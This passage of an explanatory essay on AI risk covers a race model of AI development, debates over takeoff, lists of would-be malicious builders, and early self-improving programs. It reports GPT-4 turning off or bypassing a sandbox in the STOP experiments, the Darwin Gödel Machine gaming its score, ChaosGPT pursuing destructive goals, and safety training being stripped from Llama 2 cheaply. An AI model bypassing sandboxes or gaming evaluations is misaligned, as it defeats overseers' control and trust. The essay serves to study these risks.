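|---|---|---|
| Survey of 26 contributors to technology reports, 2005 | Human-level AI | Median 2085 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Human-level AI | 41% said never |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Superintelligence, given massive new funding | 50% by 2045, 90% by 2100 (medians) |
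| Oxford conference, 2011 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 (medians) |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Human-level AI | By 2030 |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | AI surpasses humans | Well before 2050 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion | By 2060 |
| David Chalmers, philosopher | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% by 2100 |
| Michael Nielsen, physicist | Intelligence explosion | Between 0.2% and about 70% by 2100 |
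| Rodney Brooks and Douglas Hofstadter | Intelligence explosion | Probably not this century |

Most people who gave dates expected decades of further work. Yudkowsky, who had once hoped to build a seed AI by 2010, had moved his date half a century later. The conference medians are probably biased toward early dates, since people who think AGI is far off have less reason to attend a conference about it.

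Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* multiplies the probabilities of three steps. For the step in which machines bootstrap themselves to much greater intelligence, Nielsen thought a reasonable person could give any probability from 10% to 90%. Going higher would ignore bottlenecks nobody had yet understood, and going lower would require some deep insight into why the step was impossible. Multiplying three ranges of about that width gives a range so wide that it provides almost no information.

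All of these dates are for capability. Without a similar estimate for safety, they can't tell us which would come first.

### A model of the race

Even a finished theory of safety would be of little use if builders skipped it to save time. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 of an AI arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. It works as follows:

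- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is "enmity", which runs from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

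When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would benefit from changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of precaution, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.

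If each team knows only its own capability, the same reasoning gives s = c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In both cases, s is also capped at 1.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1), µ is 1.5, and their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose s = 0.75, and the stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If each knows its own capability, the stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker 0.45. The stronger team still wins, but the risk rises to 40%.

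When both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team knows that it will lose unless it reduces its precautions. With e = 1, losing is worth nothing to it, so it is willing to drop its precautions to zero, for a score of 0.9. To match that score, the leader can set s no higher than 0.3. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster is 70%.

Those figures are for one particular pair of teams. Averaging over every capability the teams might draw, with µ still at 1.5, gives these chances of disaster:

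| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

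More surprisingly, the model's outcome is always safest when teams have no information. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the enmity between teams, as the first and last rows show. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge, or sometimes keep their progress secret, but they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### What the model leaves out

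Nobody has measured µ or e for a real AI race, so the percentages are not forecasts. They also depend heavily on the assumption that safety slows a team down, which is built into the winning rule, c − s. If precautions slowed teams half as much, so that the highest c − s/2 won, the risk for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 would fall from 50% to 15% when teams know their own capability, and from 52% to 30% when everything is public. If precautions made a team faster, perhaps because an AI that reliably follows instructions is also easier to develop, there would be no race to the bottom, because every team would choose total safety.

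The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that any team can achieve total safety by going slowly enough. This means that somebody has already solved alignment and the solution only takes time to apply. Muehlhauser's complaint was that nobody had solved it. If the best safety level that anyone knows how to reach is 0.6, the winner runs at least a 40% risk however slowly it goes. Merging the teams would stop them from cutting corners, but they would still not know how to solve alignment.

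No team in the model wants a disaster. The teams are like builders who knowingly leave out precautions or go ahead before they are ready. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### Goertzel and the missing argument

Goertzel had been the institute's director of research while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. By 2010, its supporters were leaving comments on his blog to the effect that he would kill everyone if OpenCog worked. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied that he had never seen a clear argument for this. The "scary idea" was that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Since he couldn't find the argument, he put one together himself:

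1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI started from a provably Friendly design, the result would probably not respect humans' right to exist.

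Goertzel found the first premise plausible but irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build a roughly human-like one with friendly-looking goals and raise it carefully. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed throughout history and would go on changing. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be gradual. On the last premise, he didn't think anyone could know the odds without experimenting on early systems.

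He also doubted that an AI could be proved safe. A proof about a machine in the real world depends on current physics, which may turn out to be wrong, and nobody can define "safety" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

Muehlhauser conceded the main charge in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He agreed that the scary idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through it.

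He answered the point about random minds by arguing that what people want is complicated and that they are confused about it themselves, so even a careful builder could give an AI the wrong goal. A much more capable AI would then pursue that goal very effectively. Goertzel replied, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice, so a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a really stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and thought that reason was "far weaker than intuition" on both sides.

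Goertzel was right that the institute had not justified its confidence. But differential progress can be justified without near-certainty. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity and that its ethics was a very important problem, which seems enough to justify more safety research. It less clearly justifies holding capability back, and this is where he and the institute really disagreed. He thought advanced AI might be humanity's best hope against disease and other dangerous technologies, so delay would also cause deaths. And he worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGI than about a hard takeoff.

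### Hanson's doubt that one project could leap ahead

Hanson accepted that machines might one day far surpass humans, but he didn't expect one project to get there long before the others. He argued this in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which the institute published as a book in 2013. The book opens with "UberTool", Hanson's imaginary company that uses its own tools to make better tools and so outgrows everyone else. Hanson compares it with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that better computer tools would help his team build still better ones. Other people took up the team's excellent ideas, but the team did not take over the computer industry.

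*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he rejects. In it, a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software, and its AI then improves so fast that it leaves everyone behind. Hanson thinks progress usually comes from many smaller innovations that are spread across many organisations and leak. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) agreed that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

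The institute's best reply was that by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be a glut of computers to run many fast copies of it, because Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that software was the bottleneck. A secret that rivals would need a year to replicate is a small advantage for an ordinary company, but it might be decisive for a project that could suddenly use a million copies as tireless researchers. How much the copies would achieve depends on the returns to research effort, and Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that the easiest improvements would come first.

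If Hanson is right, the race model needs changing, because second place is worth something and no single careless team settles the outcome. The model's e would be lower, and so would the risk. But this doesn't show that safety research is keeping up. If a hundred companies deployed AI that nobody knew how to align, the danger would remain, but it would be more spread out and people would have longer to notice it.

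Hanson also objected on political grounds. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he called people who would hold back progress until they could control their descendants' values "value totalitarians". Either every team would have to agree on good values, or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others, and he was wary of the power that would take. The comparison with descendants is weak, since a builder has to give an AI some goals and choosing harmless ones is hardly brainwashing. The worry about power is much harder to dismiss, because a project able to stop every other project would be dangerous even if its AI did exactly as it was told.

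### Whether anyone can study safety first

Pei Wang's objection implied that the safety research Muehlhauser wanted could not yet be done. He thought any real AGI would be adaptive, so its goals would change with experience, whatever goals its designers first gave it. Making it safe would be more like educating a child than designing a bridge, and people would learn how to do it mostly by working with "baby AGIs". He concluded that "if we don't know how to build an AGI", we have no chance of knowing how to make it safe.

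Muehlhauser replied with the institute's usual argument that an advanced AI would protect its final goals, though he agreed that its plans for reaching them would change. He also thought that researchers could already work on most of his open problems, such as finding out what humans want. And he asked whether Wang's principle, that safety requires more research on all related topics, also meant that scientists should make bird flu deadlier. Wang answered only that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

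Wang's argument that an AI's safety depends on its upbringing may be a reason not to fund safety theory. But one reader of the dialogue noticed that it is no reason to build the AI, since human upbringing often fails.

The institute had already conceded part of Wang's point. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that learning how to reduce the risks would get easier as advanced AI came closer, and that early work should therefore go to projects whose benefits would compound. Later experience also partly supports Wang, since OpenAI's current alignment methods work by training language models that did not exist in 2012.

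If he was right, safety research will always start behind, but whether it loses depends on how long people have between the first AI capable enough to learn from and the first one too capable to control. Goertzel expected gradual progress, which would leave years for experiments. The institute feared that a self-improving AI could become too capable to control before researchers and policymakers had developed adequate safety measures.

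## 2015–2025: Who might build a dangerous AI on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues' race model did not include teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. From 2015, a few researchers began listing people who might fit that description. Their lists are long, but most of the people on them could not have built an advanced AI, and most of the rest did not want a catastrophe.

### Yampolskiy's table

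In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted the ways an AI could become dangerous by their cause and timing. The table below shows his categories, with one or two of his examples in each cell.

| Cause | Before the AI is in use | After the AI is in use |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot to kill, or a programmer sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the goal of a cancer-curing AI, so that it maximises cancer |
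| By mistake | The designers choose a goal that conflicts with human values | The AI misunderstands a command, or a user gives a foolish one |
| Environment | Somebody runs a program found in a signal from aliens | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the AI friendly |
| Independently | A seed AI develops goals of its own while improving itself | A self-improving AI passes every test for years, then takes over |

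Yampolskiy thought an AI made malevolent on purpose was the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its builder could also give it every other fault in the table. He also pointed out that critics often dismissed the risks of AI as side effects of bad engineering that might never appear, a reply that doesn't work for an AI designed to be dangerous. He expected little could be done about such builders until making a malevolent AI became a crime.

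This ranks the cases by how bad each could be and leaves out how likely each one is. The argument about combining faults is also weaker than it looks, because an AI that misunderstands commands makes a poor weapon. A builder who wanted to wreck a power grid would therefore have to avoid many of the faults in the table.

The table also has no obvious place for someone who knowingly leaves alignment out but doesn't want harm. If that person launched a seed AI and it went wrong, the omission would be deliberate, the harm would be a mistake, and the AI's new goals would have arisen independently. Yampolskiy acknowledged that many problems fit several categories.

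### Eleven kinds of builder

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed who might want to create a malevolent AI. They called the list far from complete:

- militaries that want cyber-weapons and robot soldiers
- governments that want to control people or bring down other governments
- corporations that want a monopoly and will break the law to get it
- villains who want to take over the world
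- black-hat hackers who want to steal information or destroy computer systems
- doomsday cults that want to bring about the end of the world
- depressed people who want to commit suicide by AI
- psychopaths who want a place in the history books
- criminals who want an AI to take the risks and the blame for them
- "AI risk deniers", who ignore precautions to prove that AI is safe
- unethical AI safety researchers, who build a problematic AI to justify their funding

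Very few of these people want to kill everyone. A criminal needs victims with money, and a corporation needs customers. The risk deniers don't want any harm. But these people can still end up with an unfriendly AI, because Pistono and Yampolskiy's definition includes an AI that is merely indifferent to human needs.

Most safety research at the time was meant to help well-intentioned designers avoid mistakes. Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted it to deal with hostile designers too, as computer security does. If researchers invented a reliable off switch, for example, a cult could still build an AI without it. Pistono and Yampolskiy also expected malicious builders to give their AIs defences against anyone who tried to repair them. Safety measures for these cases have to work without the builder's cooperation, which suggests restricting who can get powerful computers and protecting likely targets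 better.

### Motive and means

The philosopher Émile Torres uses the term "agential risk" for the risk that arises when a person or group that might cause a catastrophe gets hold of a tool that can do it. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres complained that researchers had studied the tools in detail but had lumped the people together as "psychopaths" or "terrorists". The people matter because a world full of doomsday weapons, if everyone in it were peaceable, might be safer than a world with one such weapon and less peaceable inhabitants.

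In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) asked who would press a button that killed everyone. Such a person would have to want all other humans dead and also not mind dying. Most terrorists do not meet these conditions, because their political goals require people to be alive. One of Torres's examples is the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Most governments, including North Korea's, do not meet the conditions either.

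Torres's five categories were superintelligent AI itself, lone individuals with private grievances, radical environmentalists, apocalyptic religious groups and rogue states. Torres included states mainly because a tyranny might permanently cripple civilisation without killing everyone. Some religious groups had wanted to destroy the world and others had committed mass suicide, but Torres knew of no notable group that wanted both. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its members to survive the apocalypse.

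Efilists, who believe that all sentient life should end because it involves suffering, come closer. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* puts their number at perhaps a few hundred. In 2025, a man with similar beliefs attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, with a car bomb, killing only himself.

The 2016 account sorted people mostly by who they were and what motivated them. Torres later argued that their aims are a separate question. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting a global war, and causing human extinction. People with the same motive can have different aims. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber, wanted to end industrial society partly to protect wild nature, but he didn't want humans to die out. The Gaia Liberation Front, also motivated by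 the environment, wants human extinction.

A person's aim affects which weapon they would choose. Someone like Kaczynski would have little reason to build an advanced AI. Someone who wanted a war would probably find older methods more predictable than an AI that might rewrite its own goals. A self-modifying AI makes most sense as a weapon for someone who wants extinction and doesn't care what comes afterwards, which is the rarest aim. Someone who wants power might also build one, but would need to keep control of it.

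### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, an anonymous user gave an AI agent five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's language models in a loop. The model wrote a plan and chose an action, such as a web search. The program carried out the action and showed the model the result, and the model chose again. The user turned on a mode that let the agent act without asking permission before each step.

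ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It started a second agent to help with the research, but that agent refused because the task was harmful, and ChaosGPT could not persuade it. ChaosGPT also posted on Twitter about the bomb and wrote that humans should be eliminated. The account gained thousands of followers before Twitter suspended it.

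ChaosGPT couldn't get a hydrogen bomb through web searches and tweets, and the language models of 2023 usually got off track in long tasks. It also had no way to make itself much more capable. It could save notes, but the model's weights were on OpenAI's servers, where ChaosGPT couldn't change them and OpenAI could cut off its access. The second agent's refusal shows that safety training had some effect, but the main agent had accepted the same goals, so the attempt was harmless more because the system was weak than because of safeguards.

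Less than a month after Auto-GPT's release, a user gave it the worst goals they could think of, probably as a joke or to get an audience. Auto-GPT was a feeble early example of the off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" design that Yampolskiy had predicted. If such an agent were capable enough to carry out those goals, it would matter very little whether the user was serious.

### What each builder could afford

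By the end of 2023, the price of a capable AI depended mainly on how much of the work others had already done. Training a leading model from scratch took thousands of specialised chips and a large expert staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Altering an existing model was far cheaper. Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, for less than $200 using a single graphics chip. Giving harmful instructions to an existing model, as ChaosGPT's user did, cost even less.

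The entries below roughly match those prices to the builders on the 2016 list. They are judgements, because nobody has surveyed these builders' resources.

| Builder | Skill, money and computing power | Most ambitious realistic project | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militaries and governments | The richest can get all three | Train a leading model | They want an AI that obeys them, and they want to survive |
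| Corporations | A handful have all three | Train a leading model | They need customers and a working economy |
| Criminals and black-hat hackers | Good programmers, moderate funds, rented or stolen computers | Alter an open-weight model, or steal a better one | Most of them want money |
| Doomsday cults and villains | Varies greatly; Aum had trained chemists | Alter an open-weight model | Recruiting AI experts without attracting attention |
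| Depressed people and psychopaths acting alone | Usually little of any | Instruct an existing model | The model's own limits and safeguards |
| AI risk deniers | Anything from a laptop to a leading company | Whatever their employer can build | None, once they have the resources |
| Unethical safety researchers | High skill, sometimes access to a leading model | Sabotage a model from inside | Colleagues may notice |

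The people with the worst intentions mostly have the fewest resources. People who deny the risk are an exception, because they can hold senior jobs at well-funded companies and see no reason to stop if they don't believe in the danger.

Building a self-modifying AI is harder than altering a chatbot. Removing a model's safety training doesn't make it better at AI research, so a model too weak to improve itself stays too weak. A cult with one rented computer would also have trouble testing the improvements its AI suggested. How much trouble depends on whether extra research effort can make up for a lack of computing power, which is unsettled. If it can, a small group with a good enough stolen or downloaded model might get surprisingly far. Costs for small groups were also falling.

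Stealing a model, or sabotaging one from inside the company developing it, avoids most of the expense of building one. Yampolskiy noted that a programmer, a tester or even a janitor might have the access needed to make an AI unsafe. Theft or sabotage is probably the most worrying route for a small group, because success depends on the company's security and very little on the group's budget.

In a 2020 study of biological attacks, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson concluded that most of the risk came from the few powerful actors, though they thought that could change if technology made the steps of an attack easier. In their model, an attacker must get through a series of steps. If there are ten steps, a group with a 50% chance at each has about a 0.1% chance of finishing, while a group with a 90% chance at each has about a 35% chance. Weak groups could in principle make up for their low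 chances with numbers, but in this example it would take more than 350 of them to produce as many expected successes as one of the stronger groups.

### Who was trying to build general AI

The powerful actors are also easier to count. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to find every active project to build AGI and identified 45 in 30 countries. Most were based in the United States, and most were not working on safety.

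Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated Baum's 2017 survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries. Almost all of the increase from the 2017 count came from searching more thoroughly. When they added the projects that Baum had missed, the total for 2017 rose to 70.

Of the 72 projects, 32 were based in the United States and five in China. Six operated in both countries, which suggests that the two were not in much of an arms race. Several people who had argued about self-improving AI, including Goertzel, Wang, Schmidhuber and Lenat, had their own projects on the list.

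| Attitude to AGI safety in 2020 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Active: dedicated work on safety | 18 |
| Moderate: acknowledged the problem but had no dedicated work | 12 |
| Dismissive: argued that the concerns were mistaken | 4 |
| Unknown | 38 |

A quarter of the projects were known to be working on safety, compared with 16 of 70 in the revised 2017 count. The true share could be higher, because a project may work on safety without saying so publicly.

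Counting projects can also mislead, since the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Of the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI both worked on safety, and the other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were European efforts to simulate brains. By 2026, OpenAI was one of several companies openly pursuing self-improving AI, while most of the small projects had little influence on the field. The quality of the safety work at a few big companies is therefore a better guide to the danger than the low overall share.

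No project said that it wanted to hurt anyone. The most common stated goals were benefiting humanity (38 projects) and advancing knowledge (26). Stated goals are weak evidence of real intentions, because only three projects said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 were at companies. A group with malicious plans would be even less likely to publish them. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found six projects that were running in 2017 but weren't publicly visible then, so there were probably a few hidden ones in 2020 too.

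The survey found less military involvement than Yampolskiy's 2015 claim that militaries funded most AI researchers might suggest. Nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military ties, mostly grants for basic research. For most of the rest, the survey could not determine whether such ties existed, and it would have missed any secret programme.

### People who would accept being replaced

Some people with influence in AI don't fit Torres's button test, because they wouldn't want everyone dead for its own sake but might accept the end of humanity if something better took over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists". Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, names several people whom they consider part of this tendency, but their reasons differ a great deal:

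- Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thinks that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people leave digital minds free. The wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who was recalling an argument between Page and Elon Musk.
- Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, says the great moral aim of AGI should be a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place.
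- Derek Shiller, a philosopher, argues from scarce resources. If the same resources could support artificial creatures with better lives than ours, he thinks we should eventually "engineer our extinction" and make room for them.
- Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed their existence.

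Yudkowsky is an odd fit for this list. He agreed to a trade in a thought experiment, which is very different from working to bring it about. He doesn't think anyone faces that choice, and in 2023 he wrote that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

Torres calls the whole tendency "digital eugenics" and regards it as a form of support for human extinction. Their best argument is that some definitions of humanity don't require biological humans. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological. Under definitions like these, every living person could die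 without human extinction, as long as a suitable AI remained. Two people who both say they want to prevent extinction may therefore want quite different things.

That warning is useful, but someone can fit a broad definition without supporting killing. Torres reports that most supporters of extinction reject violence, and that many would accept extinction only through people choosing not to have children. Torres's claim that the view is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley rests mainly on a few prominent people and on the impressions of the technologist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who hold it. Attending an event isn't good evidence that someone holds the view either. Vox reported that at one invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool for people. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether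 a broader label that Torres helped coin, for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, is informative.

Some successionists would be careful builders. Faggella wants a worthy successor to humanity, so he too would consider an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with paperclips a failure. He would need to solve much of the alignment problem first. Page's reported view is more dangerous in practice, because it implies that hardly any such work is necessary. Yudkowsky assumed much the same in 1999.

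Accelerationists who only oppose slowing AI down hold a different position. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that delaying AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and he said that machines work for us. His stated reasons would count against faster progress if he became convinced it would end with AI replacing humanity, while Shiller's might not. The two groups overlap, though. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

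### Mistakes and malice

Several years before anyone drew up these lists, Yudkowsky (2007) gave a reason to worry less about villains. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he observed that few people would destroy the world on purpose, which makes the possibility of destroying it by mistake very worrying. People easily believe that they understand AI much better than they do, as Yudkowsky's own plans from 1999 illustrate, and they might cause a catastrophe with an AI that they were confident would do something else.

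Torres agreed that accidents could be the bigger threat, and used the button to show why. If 500 people each had a button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a decade would be over 99%. The result depends heavily on how many people have a button. With the same 1% risk each, the chance per decade would have been about 52% if all 72 projects from 2020 had been able to build a dangerous AI, and about 4% if only the four largest had.

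Yampolskiy could answer that mistakes can at least be fixed, since a builder who makes one will usually want help. This is a good reason not to ignore malice, and the balance between the two risks could change as alignment improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers can build a dangerous AI, and that over a decade each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by mistake and a 0.01% chance of causing one deliberately. The total risk would be about 18% from mistakes and 0.1% from malice. With 10,000 such developers, a catastrophic mistake would be almost certain, and the risk from malice would be about 63%. If a reliable alignment method then cut each developer's chance of a mistake to one in a million, the total risk from mistakes would fall to about 1%, but the risk from malice would still be 63%.

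## 2023–2025: The first programs that improve their own code

From 2023, researchers got self-modification to work by testing whether changes to the code helped, instead of requiring a proof first as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine did. Language models had become good enough at programming to suggest sensible changes, including changes to the scaffolds that ran them.

Four systems differ mainly in what they can change and in what judges the result.

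| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | What judges a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | The scaffold that asks a model to improve other programs | The model's weights | Scores on small algorithmic puzzles |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code for solving programming tasks | The model's weights, and the rules for choosing and keeping variants | Coding benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) |
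| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Any code its user marks, including code for training Google's models | The weights of the models that suggest changes | A scoring program that the user writes |
| SEAL (2025) | A model's weights, through training text and settings that the model picks | The method of training | Questions with known answers |

### An improver that improves itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program that takes some code, uses a language model to write possible improvements, tests them and returns the best version. The researchers ran this program on its own code, then ran the improved version on itself, and repeated this for several rounds.

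With GPT-4 as the model, average scores on a code-breaking puzzle rose over the first three rounds. A version of the improver from the fourth round beat the original on five tasks it had never practised, raising the score on one of them from 21% to 75%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average scores fell, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%. A weak model can damage the improver, which then makes worse edits.

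Some of the changes removed safeguards. Zelikman and colleagues had included a setting that ran new code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. In 10,000 attempts, GPT-4 turned off or bypassed the sandbox 0.42% of the time, usually with a comment about efficiency, and a written warning made no significant difference. When nothing enforced the limits on how often a program could call the model, programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver was more likely to select them even without bad intentions from anyone.

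### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025, a team from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI applied the same idea to a complete coding agent. The starting agent of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, was deliberately simple. It consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. Since the agent is itself a folder of code, improving it is an ordinary programming job. The process works like this:

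1. The machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting one.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
5. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets about 50 more, and on the main benchmark the strongest children get another 140.
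6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule in step 2 gives each agent a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where a is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. Here is how that works out for three made-up agents:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
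|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely to be picked as the next parent, because the machine has already tried four of its children. Even the worst agent can be picked. This turned out to be useful, because two of the changes that led to the eventual winner on the main benchmark lowered the score at first.

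That benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%, about level with the best open-source agent designed by people. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the share from 14.2% to 30.7%. The machine's changes to its own code let it view particular lines of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These are sensible features for a coding tool, but they are not new ideas about AI.

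The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went to testing. A 60-task test cost about $350, and 41 of the 80 new agents worked well enough to be tested this way, for a total of about $14,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts switched off. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
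|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version without recursion, the starting agent makes every edit, so improved agents never make further improvements. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full version. Recursion seems to account for the other 11, and it also made the agents better editors. In the full version, 51% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% without recursion. So a modest form of the feedback loop that Good described in 1965 exists in a working program. The comparison slightly favors the full version, which cost more than twice as much to run.

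### What a test can't guarantee

A test, unlike a proof, covers only the tasks in it. If an agent would solve 40% of a whole benchmark, its score on 60 random tasks will be below 34% or above 46% about a third of the time. Small improvements are therefore hard to detect, and the top score in a large archive is probably partly luck. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38% of the sample but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

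Most of the rest of the improvement seems to be real. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never seen, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The improvement also held with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks will be better at rewriting itself. This is plausible, but fixing a bug in a web framework takes a different skill from choosing how an agent should work. In their system, many of those choices came from o1 and a set of fixed instructions.

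More worryingly, tests don't preserve a system's goals, which the Gödel machine's proofs were meant to do. Anything the benchmark doesn't measure can disappear without lowering the score. Zhang and colleagues warn that misalignment could grow this way over successive generations. They kept the agents in sandboxes with time limits and found no harmful behaviour, but in a side experiment their system gamed its score.

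### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

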